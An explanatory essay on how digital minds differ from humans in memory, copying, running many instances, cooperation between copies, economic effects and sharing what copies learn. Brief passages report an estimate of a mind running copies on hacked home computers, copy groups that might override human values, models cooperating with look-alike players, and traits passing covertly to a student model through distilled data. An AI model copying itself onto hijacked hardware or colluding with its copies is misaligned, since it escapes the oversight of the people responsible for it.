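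Larger models can hold more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. The link between size and factual knowledge is strong enough that the paper uses a model's knowledge to estimate its size when its maker keeps that secret.

When the model hasn't retained a fact, it can still produce an answer, because it generates true and false statements in the same way, one likely token at a time. If it has retained that a minor poet was French and lived in the nineteenth century, but not when the poet was born, a birth date in the 1840s is a likely continuation, and the resulting sentence looks just like one with a correctly remembered date.

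Training can make models decline to answer more often. In 2025 OpenAI reported results for two of its small models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got about a quarter right and nearly all the rest wrong, because it almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5 thinking mini got slightly fewer right but declined about half the questions, which cut its wrong answers to about a quarter of all questions. Its memory was no better, but the answers it gave were more likely to be right.

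### Four chunks and a million tokens

Bostrom says that human working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about, has room for only four or five chunks. A chunk can be large, because it can stand for something already in long-term memory. The letters F-B-I-N-A-S-A are seven chunks to someone who doesn't know the abbreviations and two to someone who does. A language model's context window of a million tokens holds about 770,000 words.

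Bostrom warns that comparing working memory directly with a computer's memory would be misleading, and comparing it with a context window is misleading too. A context window is more like a book open on a desk. All the text is there, but the model has to find the relevant parts again for each token it writes. Working memory also keeps track of intermediate results, such as the digit to carry in mental arithmetic. A language model has to do this with the numbers that pass between its layers, or by writing the results as text.

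*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of tracking with a version of the cup-and-ball game that has 100 tables, each with five cups and three hidden balls. The prompt lists one swap of two cups after another, and the model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. Anyone following that table has to remember only three positions, however long the list is. But with prompts of 512,000 tokens, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing strategies on this game and two similar tasks.

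Smaller models had trouble with much shorter lists. Qwen 3.5 30B started writing out each swap from a 128,000-token prompt and ran out of space at the 817th.

Yen and colleagues made the game harder by limiting how much the models could write and telling them not to use code, since many real situations are too untidy for a program to track. A model allowed to write a short program could solve the game easily. People could solve it with pen and paper, but they would need 12 to 19 hours just to read the longest prompts. The results show that a huge context window doesn't by itself provide a larger working memory, though a model can often make up for this with tools.

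### What happens as texts get longer

In the simplest test of a context window, a model must find a sentence hidden in a long text. Leading models now do this almost perfectly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on harder tasks, such as tracing the links between eight items scattered through a text, answering questions from many documents and repairing code, with texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Each score is an average over all lengths up to a limit, with more weight on the longer texts.

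| Model | Average score up to 128,000 tokens | Average score up to 1 million tokens | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |

These overall scores understate the problem because a third of each comes from tests that are the same in both columns. On the task with eight scattered items, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 85 to 50 and GPT-5.2's from 88 to 47. Their averages on texts between 128,000 and a million tokens must therefore have been only about 45 and 42. GPT-5.2 still averaged 98 at learning to classify things from examples in its prompt. Some models' scores fell partly because the testing program cut out the middle of any text that was too long for the model's context window.

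Yen and colleagues also found that simple recall held up much better than other abilities as texts got longer. When the length increased from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, performance on some of their tasks fell by as much as 80 percent, even on tasks where a longer text should help. In one of these, a model reads a chess player's past games and predicts the player's next move in a new position. More games reveal more about the player's style, and some models improved at first, but most got worse as the record grew.

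In another task, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict market movements from columns of numbers. It noticed that in two examples the answer was the last number in the list, assumed that this was always so, and got the answer wrong. The rest of the data in its context window contained plenty of evidence against this rule, but the model didn't check it.

A model's accuracy on a long text also depends on where the relevant fact appears and how hard the task is. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested two language models and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that leading models handled several simple tasks well at 128,000 tokens but did far worse as the tasks became harder.

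Longer texts can also lead models to invent more. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents in their context windows, including questions about things the documents never mentioned. As the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers to 3 percent of the questions about unmentioned things at 32,000 tokens and 12 percent at 128,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure rose from 42 to 54 percent.

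None of these tests included the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. They also didn't include people. Someone who read a million tokens once might remember the main points well but would recall far fewer details than any of the tested models.

### Whether forgetting helps

A model can handle a long context by compaction, which means replacing the older part with a short summary and carrying on from there. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that leading open models lost little or no accuracy on a wide range of long tasks when they compacted their context often. Compaction also saves money, because a token can cost up to seven times as much to generate at the end of a long context as at the beginning. The summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter, so an agent is safer if it also keeps the full text in a file.

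*The Mind of a Mnemonist*, by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, describes the best-known case of a human memory that seemed to keep too much. Its subject, whom Luria called S., could recall long tables of digits many years after seeing them, but he found faces hard to recognize because their expressions kept changing. Given a table whose rows ran 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-5, 3-4-5-6 and so on, he memorized it as if the digits were random and didn't notice the pattern. S. also had unusually strong synaesthesia, in which sounds produce colours and tastes, so his memory may not have caused these difficulties.

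People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Jill Price, the first person researchers identified with the condition, found the constant memories exhausting. But others live happily with it, which suggests that remembering a great deal doesn't have to interfere with thinking. Their memories aren't perfect, either. In a 2013 study by Lawrence Patihis and colleagues, 20 people with the condition were as likely as other people to "remember" words that had not been on a list they had studied.

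Experiments on neural networks give a more precise reason to think that limited memory can be useful. The multiplication table for numbers from 1 to 100, for example, has 10,000 answers. Storing them separately takes about 13 bits each, or 130,000 bits in all. A network with 10,000 weights can store only about 36,000 bits, so it can't get every answer right unless it learns something like the rule for multiplication.

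When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they were full. The models' predictions for new text got worse as the amount of training data approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues theorize that the predictions improved because a full network has to save space by storing what different passages have in common.

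A network can also learn a general rule without running out of room to memorize. Grokking, the late switch from memorizing examples to using a rule, usually happens when training also pushes the weights towards zero, which favours one simple rule over many separate memories. So networks may generalize because of pressure to find a compact solution, and that pressure can apply to large networks too. A digital mind can then keep general knowledge in its weights and exact records in its files.

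Two advantages are established. Digital storage is larger and more exact than human memory, though people can use the same disks, and large language models can recall more facts than any one person. Networks have more memory capacity than brains only if the brain's capacity is measured by what people recall instead of by counting synapses. Whether they have a larger working memory depends on the task, because a long context helps much more with looking things up than with keeping track of changes. The idea that an emulation could have a better memory than the person it copies is speculative. Claims that language models have perfect memory are overstated, because their weights don't retain most of the text they are trained on and the models can overlook or misuse what is in their context windows.

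## Copying a trained mind

A language model's weights are ordinary computer files, so anyone who has them can copy them exactly. Nobody can copy a surgeon's knowledge and skill this way. It is not obvious what a second copy of a model adds, though, since it has the same information as the first and tends to make the same mistakes.

### What a copy contains

Copying a model's weights to another computer transfers everything that training produced. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's three trillion weights take up 3 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection can send them in four minutes.

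Copying a running state also preserves an instance's work in progress. The state includes the text in the context window and the record of that text in the chip's memory. For the older Llama model, whose record reaches 68.7 gigabytes, the same connection would transfer the record in less than six seconds. Two instances that start from the same state will write the same text if they also use the same random numbers and do their arithmetic in the same order. Normally a program picks each token partly at random, so their texts soon differ.

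Starting a new instance requires neither kind of copying if the chips already hold the weights. The program opens an empty context window, as it does whenever someone begins a new chat. The new instance has all the model's skills but has no information about what the other instances are doing.

Genewein and colleagues compare a program's code to DNA and its memory state to a lifetime's experience. Two copies of a brain emulation would remember the same childhood, unlike identical twins, who share only DNA. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether such a copy would be a new person or another instance of the same one.

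### Training once

According to Sotala, a person needs nearly two or even three decades after birth before doing productive work, depending on the job. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, at 2010 prices. Most of this time and expense has to be repeated for every person, while a copy of a trained digital mind needs only hardware to run on. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an operator could immediately replace a deleted mind with a fully developed copy of the newest version.

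Copying also makes it worthwhile to spend more on training. If a company spends $10 million teaching a model to read X-rays and runs a million copies, the training costs $10 per copy. No hospital could justify spending $10 million to train one radiologist. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes only a few dozen. Copying duplicates flaws too, so if a model has learned to miss one kind of fracture, every copy will miss it.

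### How many copies the training hardware can run

Of the roughly 6 FLOP per weight that training takes for each token, 2 go to predicting the token and 4 to calculating the gradient. A finished model only has to predict, so it needs only the first 2. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio of three to one. For a model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens,

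tokens the same computing could generate = 6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D*

If a company trains a model on 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens in 100 days, the same hardware could generate 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens in the next 100 days, whatever the model's size. That is about 6.9 million tokens a second, enough for about 140,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each.

Actual numbers are lower, mainly because chips use their arithmetic units less efficiently when generating text than during training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that chips generating text achieve 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed. If a company's chips reached 40 percent during training but only 10 percent afterwards, the number of copies would fall to 35,000.

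Long texts further reduce the number of copies. If each of the 140,000 copies kept a 68.7-gigabyte record, the records alone would fill the memory of about 50,000 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Reading also uses computing power, and an agent may read far more than it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) predicts a shortage of computing power soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents working with long contexts.

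The formula could also underestimate the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to use as much computing as pretraining, or more. If these stages double the total computing used for training, the hardware could run twice as many copies as the formula gives.

One copy may do more or less work than one person. At 50 tokens a second, a copy writes 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. By that measure, the 140,000 copies could do the work of 75,000 to 750,000 people, but only on tasks the model can do.

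The same method gave about 7 million digital workers for OpenAI's hardware in 2025, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain gives about 100,000. The estimates differ because nobody knows how to convert tokens or FLOP into human work.

Forecasts for later systems are much higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. At the forecast's figure of 500 words a second for each copy, they would produce nearly 100 times as many tokens as the 140,000 copies. The forecast depends on large efficiency gains before then. *Counting AGIs* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's estimate of perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents".

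A mind could also run copies on other people's hardware. Sotala calculated that a mind needing 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second could run 12,000 copies if it hacked as many home computers as the largest criminal networks of the time did, and if each computer were a hundred times faster than in 2012. Today's largest models would be hard to run this way, because they need terabytes of memory and very fast connections between chips.

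### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use extra copies on a hard problem is to have each one try it separately. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, it found at least one working fix for 56 percent, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system at the time.

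If every attempt at every problem had an independent 15.9 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 82 percent of the problems. The actual gain was much smaller because problems differ in difficulty. A model may solve one problem nine times out of ten and another once in ten thousand, and extra attempts hardly help with either.

Programmers can run tests to find out which repair works. Without such a check, someone has to choose among the answers, usually by taking the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of including the right answer. But with a thousand attempts, the most common answer will almost certainly be wrong, so choosing it is less reliable than asking once.

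In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) call this difference between producing a right answer and recognizing it the "identifiability gap". They find that votes settle within a few dozen attempts, after which more attempts use more computation without improving the choice. Copies are therefore most useful in work such as programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the result, although a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

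### When models make the same mistakes

Groups of people often outperform individuals because their errors partly cancel out. Bay and Yearick borrow a formula from survey research, where people in one household tend to answer alike, to calculate how many independent observations a set of correlated ones is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred observations are equivalent to 9.2 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 9.9. The equivalent number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case. Bay and Yearick use the formula to measure a model's success rate, not to choose an answer, but it also applies to averaging forecasts.

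*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had said the models were related. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem of shared errors.

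A majority vote among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

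Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8 percent. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2 percent. The gap is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that nearly all current models fail on some of the same questions for a common reason.

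Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that adding more models does little by itself. Among models of similar quality, a mixed group did better than repeated answers from one model. Copies of a single model vary even less, unless they receive different information or instructions.

### When a team beats one agent

Copies can also talk to each other or divide up the work. Such teams often look better than they are because they use more computing power than the single agent they compete with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies to correct for this. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten one quick answer from a single model, the team tied or lost when the single model could make several attempts and take a vote. Overall, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that made several attempts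 or had a matched budget.

In one of these studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and a simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7 percent of the time. When the agents went on to debate, accuracy fell to 71.5 percent, even though the debate used extra computing.

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that a round of debate corrects 20 percent of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10 percent of those who are right. If 80 percent start with the right answer, 4 percent of all agents switch to it and 8 percent abandon it, leaving 76 percent who are right. With these rates, debate raises accuracy only in groups where fewer than two-thirds of the agents start with the right answer.

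Tran and Kiela (2026) give a more general argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, so an agent that reads everything has at least as much information as one that relies on another agent's summary. In their experiments, single agents matched or beat teams when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. Their theory assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which current models don't do with long texts, so they expect teams to become competitive when a single agent starts to use its context poorly.

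Agents can gain from conferring when each holds different evidence. If three agents each hold one binary digit and must say whether the sum is odd, no agent can do better than guess on its own, but together they can be certain. They still have to share the right facts and use them. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents that held different pieces of evidence and debated scored lower than random guessing among the four options.

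In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups with matched amounts of computing. A team with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Agents working without a coordinator also let far more mistakes through to the final result.

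Teams of agents usually stopped helping once a single agent got more than about 45 percent of the tasks right. As models improve, they will pass this threshold on more tasks. But the threshold is only a rough guide, because the formula behind it explained only about 37 percent of the variation in results.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents only tied with a single agent, even when the team used two to three times as much computation. *WybeCoder* (2026) found that dividing a programming task into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but not Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. By contrast, *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without a mistake by treating every step as a separate job. An agent that got 99.99 percent of steps right would make,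 on average, about 100 mistakes over as many steps.

Most of these experiments measure accuracy for a fixed amount of computing, but not how long the work takes. A company with idle chips may be willing to use ten times the computing to finish sooner, and teams of agents have completed very large projects quickly. Copies also don't need to cooperate when they have separate jobs. Ten thousand instances can answer ten thousand customers at once, and each additional instance adds about as much as the one before.

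Genewein and colleagues suggest that human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities. Identical copies of a trained mind can clearly work in parallel, but it is an open question whether they can also benefit from variety, perhaps by starting with different prompts.

### Do copies share goals?

Bostrom argues that a group of identical programs with a common goal would avoid the coordination problems of human organizations. Sotala calls the same advantage "perfect co-operation" and explains it using the economist Mancur Olson's work on free riders. If a thousand fishermen would all benefit from a new harbour wall, each has a reason to let the other 999 build it. Minds that cared only about the wall would all help, without contracts or supervision.

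In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion as long as other copies survived. Shulman thinks such groups could help solve global coordination problems but could also override human values. Replying in *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson restates the general argument that coordination brings huge gains, that shared values make it easier, and that giving a group's members the same values takes little effort.

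A copied mind has goals in the same words as the original's, but those words may refer to different things. If two copies both want the harbour wall to exist, they want the same thing. But if each wants to keep "my family" or "my savings", each wants the same family or bank account for itself, and only one can have it. Exact copying can therefore create rivals with identical motives. Giving a program impersonal goals is easier than removing self-interest from an emulated person. In *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, Hanson expects groups of copies to coordinate to advertise their common abilities, while individual copies show off their own identities and their loyalty to their teams.

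Instances of a language model can also have opposite goals because they work for different people. One may try to sell a car for as much as possible while another, with the same weights, tries to buy it cheaply.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similarity leads to cooperation in such cases. It used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

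The reasoning may change when the players think alike. Suppose that both plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the other will make the same switch with probability *b*, the expected score is

5 × (1 − *b*) + 1 × *b* = 5 − 4*b*

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 points when the players are independent but only 1 when they are exact copies. If *b* measures their similarity from 0 (independent) to 1 (exact copies), defecting no longer beats the 3 points from cooperating once *b* reaches 0.5. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, your own choice is evidence about what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, the connection is irrelevant unless your choice causes the other player's.

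All eight modern models that Kundu and colleagues tested defected essentially every time in the ordinary game. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 percent. Six models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, and most of them switched fully at 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never at 100 percent.

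The models' written reasoning seldom mentions the common good and shows that they cooperated mostly because they expected to score more themselves, not because they shared a goal. Some also responded to similarity scores that the researchers had generated at random, so a false score might lead them to cooperate with a player that would exploit them.

Cooperation was much harder with more than two players. In the researchers' theory, a good result is guaranteed only if every other player makes the same switch. At 95 percent similarity, the chance of this is about 63 percent with nine other players and less than 1 percent with 99. The theory predicts full cooperation between exact copies, but Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are rarely exact copies in practice, because they would need the same model, software and instructions. The experiments used artificial games and few trials, and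 instances that a company trained to work together might behave quite differently.

### What a population of copies would earn

Hanson has argued since 1994 that copying would push wages down. Suppose a digital mind can do a job worth $50 an hour on hardware that costs $3 an hour. Its owner profits by making copies until there are so many that an hour of their work sells for little more than $3. Employers would copy whichever capable mind accepted the lowest pay. A person doing the same job could not live on that wage.

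*The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a world of brain emulations, describes employers copying whole teams and deleting most copies after a short task. Sotala adds that the copies would be poor individually but might control great wealth as a group if they could cooperate.

Shulman and Bostrom generalize the argument to all digital minds. A human population that grows by 1 percent a year takes about 1,400 years to grow a millionfold. Digital minds could grow that much in 20 years if their hardware doubled every year. Shulman and Bostrom expect such growth to continue until something else, such as natural resources, becomes scarce. Wages might then be too low for humans or older digital minds to survive on.

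Epoch AI argues that copying also makes growth faster than it would be with human workers. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and they can also train a better model for all the copies to use:

output ∝ *I* × *T*<sup>*c*</sup>

In earlier work, Epoch AI estimated that doubling the computing spent on training a model roughly halves the computing needed to run copies of it for the same output. Doubling the computing spent on both training and running copies would therefore roughly quadruple output. This relationship holds only over a limited range, perhaps a few factors of ten. It also assumes that twice as many copies produce twice as much, which is reasonable for customer service but not for a single hard problem.

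All these arguments require copies that can do whole jobs. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of programming for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a person, but only on tasks the model could finish. If each job still includes something only people can do, cheap copies could make that part more valuable. The arguments also require hardware to stay cheap as demand rises, because a shortage of chips would keep the price of copies up.

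Wages would fall less if copying were restricted. A company with the only copy of a valuable skill could limit the supply and charge more. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that a group of copies could lose its livelihood if its software were stolen even once. They also argue for rules on making digital minds. If anyone could mass-produce loyal voters, democracies would have to regulate copying or give up the principle of one person, one vote. A basic income for every mind would soon become unaffordable if each new copy could claim it.

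Trained networks can already be copied exactly, and a skill that a model learned once can be given to every instance. Emulations could be just as easy to copy, if anyone ever builds one. Running more copies helps a lot when they do separate jobs or when a computer can check their answers, but having them vote or debate often adds little. The claim that copies cooperate because they are copies is overstated, although copies with the same impersonal goal might cooperate better than people do. The prediction that copying will drive wages down to the cost of hardware is speculative.

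## Sharing what separate copies learn

Two copies of a trained model start with the same knowledge, but each may then learn things the other doesn't. Bostrom argues that digital minds could quickly remove these differences by swapping data files, while people need long periods of training and mentorship. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, he imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronize their databases regularly, so that each copy knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour.

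Genewein and colleagues think that this kind of sharing could make the culture of advanced AI systems evolve much faster than human culture. People have to compress what they know into words, which listeners then have to unpack, and some of it gets lost on the way. Digital minds could use words too, but they also have other methods:

| Method | What the copies exchange | What they need in common |
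|---|---|---|
| Averaging gradients | Gradients, usually after every batch of examples | The same weights |
| Merging | Finished weights | The same starting weights, and not too much change since |
| Add-on weights | A small file of extra weights | The same base model |
| Distillation | Text, or the probabilities of each token | Similar tokens, if they exchange probabilities |
| Notes and code | Ordinary files | The ability to read or run them |

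### Averaging gradients

In an October 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says he realized in early 2023 that neural networks on digital computers are a better form of computation than brains "because they can share better". He imagines a thousand copies of a network, each reading a different part of the internet. Each copy calculates how its weights should change, and then all the copies change their weights by the average of those changes.

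Two copies of a very small model are enough to show how this works. The model estimates how long a delivery takes:

minutes = *a* × kilometres + *b* × stops

Both copies start with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. The first trains on a one-kilometre trip without stops that took 4 minutes. The second trains on a delivery inside one building, with one stop and no distance, that took 1 minute. Each copy had predicted 2 minutes. If the loss is the square of the error, the gradients are:

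| | Gradient for *a* | Gradient for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | −4 | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | 2 |
| Average | −2 | 1 |

With a step size of 0.1, both copies raise *a* to 2.2 and lower *b* to 1.9. The copies are identical again, and each has improved on a kind of delivery it never trained on. A single copy that trained on both deliveries at once would have reached the same weights.

This works only if the copies start with the same weights, because a gradient gives the slope of the loss at one setting of the weights. If the second copy had already trained on trips through heavy traffic, which had raised its *a* to 6, the first copy's gradient would raise it further, away from the correct value of 4 for normal traffic. Copies therefore have to synchronize before their weights drift far apart.

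Companies already train large language models by having copies learn from different data and share their updates, a method called data parallelism. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo showed that the copies can diverge slightly between exchanges. But all of these copies belong to one training run, and the company chooses the data each one trains on.

### Merging copies that have drifted apart

Even if copies have trained separately for a long time, engineers can still average their finished weights, but doing so risks diluting what each copy learned.

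A fire alarm could multiply its smoke and heat readings by separate weights, add up the results and go off if the total is above 1. Two copies of this alarm start with both weights at zero. One trains in a building where fires produce smoke, and the other in a building where they produce heat.

| | Smoke weight | Heat weight | Fire with smoke only | Fire with heat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 (alarm) | 0 (no alarm) |
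| Second copy | 0 | 1.5 | 0 (no alarm) | 1.5 (alarm) |
| Average of the two | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 (no alarm) | 0.75 (no alarm) |

Each copy could detect one kind of fire, but the merged alarm detects neither. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would fix this, because both weights would be 1.5. But if both copies had learned about smoke, adding would give a smoke weight of 3. Burnt toast with a smoke reading of 0.4 would then set off the merged alarm, although it would not have set off either copy.

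Averaging gradients dilutes what each copy learns, as merging copies does, but the next round of training reduces the remaining error. After a single merge, the error remains unless training continues.

Networks with several layers can fail to merge even if they have learned the same thing. Suppose two networks both predict delivery times as *a* × *b* × kilometres, where *a* and *b* are weights in successive layers. One started from positive weights and ended with both at 2, while the other started from negative weights and ended with both at −2. Both correctly predict 4 minutes per kilometre. Averaging the two networks makes both weights zero, so the merged network predicts zero minutes for every trip.

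Merging works best for versions of one pretrained model that have had only a little fine-tuning. Their weights still play much the same roles, so averaging them can keep much of what each version learned.

The need for matching weights also explains why, as Bostrom concedes, the first brain emulations could not swap memories. Two emulated people might both speak French, but they would store it in different synapses, and nobody would know which ones correspond. Copies of the same emulation would start with matching synapses, so averaging their changes might work for a while. But as connections grew and disappeared, the copies would match less and less.

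### Add-ons, teachers and notes

A more efficient way to pass on a skill is to train a small set of extra weights and leave the model's original weights unchanged. In the most common method, LoRA, the extra weights form two thin tables, and their product is added to one of the model's large tables. A large table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. Two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, have about 65,500 in total, or 0.4 percent as many.

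Any instance of the same base model can load such a file to gain the skill immediately, then unload it after the job. But the file is useless to a model with different weights, and two add-ons used together can interfere with each other, as the merged fire alarms do.

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher, so the two don't need matching weights. Averaging the predictions of many models usually improves accuracy, but running them all takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, using distillation to compress what a group of models had learned into a single model. This significantly improved the acoustic model in a heavily used commercial system.

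The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible token. If a teacher gives "doctor" a probability of 60 percent and "nurse" 30 percent, its text will contain only one of the two words, while its probabilities show how likely each was. The student therefore learns more per token from the probabilities. Even so, *Modern GLOM* (2026) notes that Hinton considers sharing weights a much higher-bandwidth method than distillation.

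Copies can also write things down. If one agent finds out that a supplier's website rejects orders placed after 4 p.m., it can tell all the others in a one-line note. If it writes a program that converts the supplier's invoices, every other agent can run the program without learning how it works. People can read, test and delete such files, which is much harder with a lesson spread over billions of weights. But a note takes up room in the context window, and many skills are hard to put into words.

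### A hundred bits or a trillion

Hinton often counts bits to compare how much digital copies and human speakers can share. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. He estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits. That is reasonable, since text carries about one bit per character and 100 characters make a sentence of nearly 20 words. By this count, the copies share about ten billion times as much in one exchange as a speaker does in a sentence.

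But the copies learn far less than a trillion bits from a trillion-bit message. A model that is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely ones gets about 2.8 bits of new information from each token, or about 2.8 million bits from a million tokens of text. The gradient it calculates from this text may take up a trillion bits or more, but it can't contain more information about the text than the text itself does. Another copy with the same weights could read the text and calculate the same gradient.

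Storage limits lead to the same conclusion. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights can hold 3.6 trillion bits. If it received a trillion bits of lasting knowledge in each of 100,000 updates, it would have to store nearly 28,000 times what it can hold.

The gap is widest when copies learn from rewards. Suppose that an agent tries to fix a program and finds out only whether it succeeded. The average information in that result is

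bits = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of success. This comes to one bit if success and failure are equally likely, 0.47 bits if the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1 percent of the time. A thousand copies that each make one attempt can get at most 1,000 bits from their rewards, however many trillions of bits they exchange afterwards. They can learn more if they also train on error messages or on a person's comments.

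Copies that exchange gradients mainly save time. If a thousand copies each read a different book and share their gradients, each can learn from all thousand books while reading only one. They could send each other the books using far fewer bits, but then every copy would have to read all of them. People can't divide up their learning like this, so the advantage Hinton describes is large, though smaller than the number of bits suggests.

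Engineers can also make the messages smaller. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes DisTrO, a method from the company Nous Research that reduces how much chips have to communicate during training. Even a short message can be very useful to a mind that already knows how to use it. For example, it takes fewer than 100 characters to tell every delivery planner in a city that the main bridge will be closed until June.

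### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that distillation can pass on more than the data seem to contain, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. Cloud's team gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data never mentioned the trait, but a student model fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

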